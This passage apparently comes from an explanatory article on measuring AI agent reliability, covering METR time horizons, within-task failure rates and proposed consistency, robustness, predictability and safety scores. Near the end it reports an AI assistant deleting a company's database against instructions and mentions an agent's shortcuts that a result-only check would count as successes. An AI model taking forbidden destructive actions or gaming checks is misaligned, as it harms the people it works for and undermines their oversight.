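All the measured figures are lower than predicted. Ord's original comparison used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which then had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes. That ratio was close enough to the predicted third that he attributed the difference to noise. The ranking of models can also depend on the success rate. In the table, Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50 per cent horizon of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80 per cent horizon, so Gemini may be the better choice for someone who needs steady results. Both estimates have wide uncertainty, however.

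Tasks of equal length aren't equally hard for an agent, and this alone could explain most of the shortfall. If an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of the tasks and one hour on the other half, its 50 per cent horizon over all the tasks is 2.6 hours and its 80 per cent horizon is 38 minutes. The ratio between the two horizons is then about four instead of three, even though the agent's failure rate is constant within every task.

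METR's results for GPT-5 are consistent with this. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 per cent chance of success on every attempt, six attempts at the same task would all have the same result only about 3 per cent of the time. Letting the agent try again therefore helps only with the tasks that had mixed results, about a third of the total.

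METR publishes no 99 per cent horizons. METR says they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could decide the result. An agent would need about 300 attempts without a failure to show that it fails no more than once in 100, by the 3/r rule used for driverless taxis. Six attempts at each of METR's 31 longest tasks would give only 186, and attempts at the same task aren't independent. The estimate would also depend heavily on the choice of curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, a constant failure rate gives a 99 per cent horizon of ten minutes, but extending METR's fitted curve gives about 20 seconds.

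### Whether agents get worse as they go on

If the failure rate is constant, an agent is no more likely to fail in the tenth hour of a task than in the first. By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind and concluded that the rate declines as a task goes on. Fergus Hamilton had also found an apparent decline by fitting more flexible curves to the data. Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves can't support this conclusion. In the example with two kinds of task, the failure rate is constant within each task. But the agent completes few of the long tasks that are hard for it, so its successes at long tasks are mostly on the easy kind, and the failure rate appears to fall.

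Zhao found a way to use repeated attempts to test whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind. The task length at which two attempts both succeed half the time should then be half the usual horizon. It should be more than half if the rate rises during a task, because doubling the length then lowers the chance of success more than repeating the task does, and less than half if the rate falls.

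In METR's data, requiring two successes shortened a typical leading model's horizon by a factor of only about 1.3 or 1.4, depending on the set of tasks, which suggests that the failure rate rises. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's results, which Zhao cites, also suggest this. The horizon for four successes in a row was about 2.4 times shorter than the usual one, whereas a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter.

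The evidence is stronger for METR's original tasks than for the enlarged set. On the original tasks, using attempts from different batches, Zhao could reject a constant or falling rate for all five leading models. On the enlarged set, Zhao could do so for three of the five models with enough data, and for none of the ten leading models in a separate analysis of tasks that METR had timed with people. The method also assumes that attempts at a task are independent, apart from the task's difficulty. If something else, such as a fault in shared equipment, makes them succeed or fail together, the rate can seem to rise when it doesn't.

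Even if the pattern is real, the agent may not be getting worse as it works. A task that takes a person eight hours may just be more than eight times as hard for an agent as one that takes an hour. To settle the question, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths, as Zhao suggests. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured reliability at each step and found that the failure rate accelerated, and that performance could collapse within 16 steps when the agent chose its own actions.

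### What an average leaves out

Two agents that each complete 80 per cent of their tasks can need very different amounts of supervision. One might always fail at the same fifth of the tasks, while the other fails at every kind of task one time in five. An employer can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it can't do, but has to check all of the second agent's work.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, proposed 12 measures of such differences. They use "reliability" more broadly than engineers who mean the probability of doing what is required, and they keep it apart from average success. For consistency, one of their measures scores each task as

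(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and takes the average over all tasks. The agent that always fails at the same tasks scores 1, and the one that fails at random scores 0.36. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so consistency is useful only alongside the success rate. Other measures cover whether the agent takes similar steps each time and uses similar amounts of time and money.

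Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing an agent's success rate under changed conditions by its normal rate. If rewording the requests lowers an agent's success rate from 80 to 60 per cent, the agent scores 0.75. They also make tools fail and rearrange the data that the agent receives. These problems can happen by accident in ordinary use, so a good score doesn't show that an agent could resist a deliberate attack.

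Predictability depends on how well an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success. The agent gives a confidence level for each result, and the score is 1 minus the average squared difference between that confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A failure at 90 per cent confidence gives a squared difference of 0.81, compared with 0.09 at 30 per cent. When stated confidence is accurate, a user can look for likely failures by checking the results with the lowest confidence.

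Rabanser and colleagues applied the measures to 15 models on two benchmarks. They found that average success had risen noticeably over two years of releases, but overall reliability had improved only slightly. Consistency and predictability needed the most work. Agents that look capable in tests can therefore still be hard to use without supervision.

They score safety separately, as

1 − (probability of breaking a rule × average severity when it happens),

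and leave it out of the overall average, because safe behaviour in 99 per cent of tasks could hide catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 per cent. But the safety score can hide the same thing. It gives severe violations a weight of 1 and minor ones a weight of 0.25, so an agent that causes severe harm in one task out of 100 scores 0.99, exactly the same as one that commits minor violations in four. Deleting a company's main database, as the software company Replit's AI assistant did despite instructions not to, would count only four times as much as a trivial breach. Horst's metric had a similar trouble with the paper bag and the child.

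*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern of mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones as common among agents. It recommends judging everything an agent does during a task. An assessor who looked only at the final result would have counted Sol's shortcuts as successes. The paper adds measures of recovery, such as how long people take to detect a failure and whether they can undo it. A deleted database does far less harm if someone notices within minutes and has a backup.
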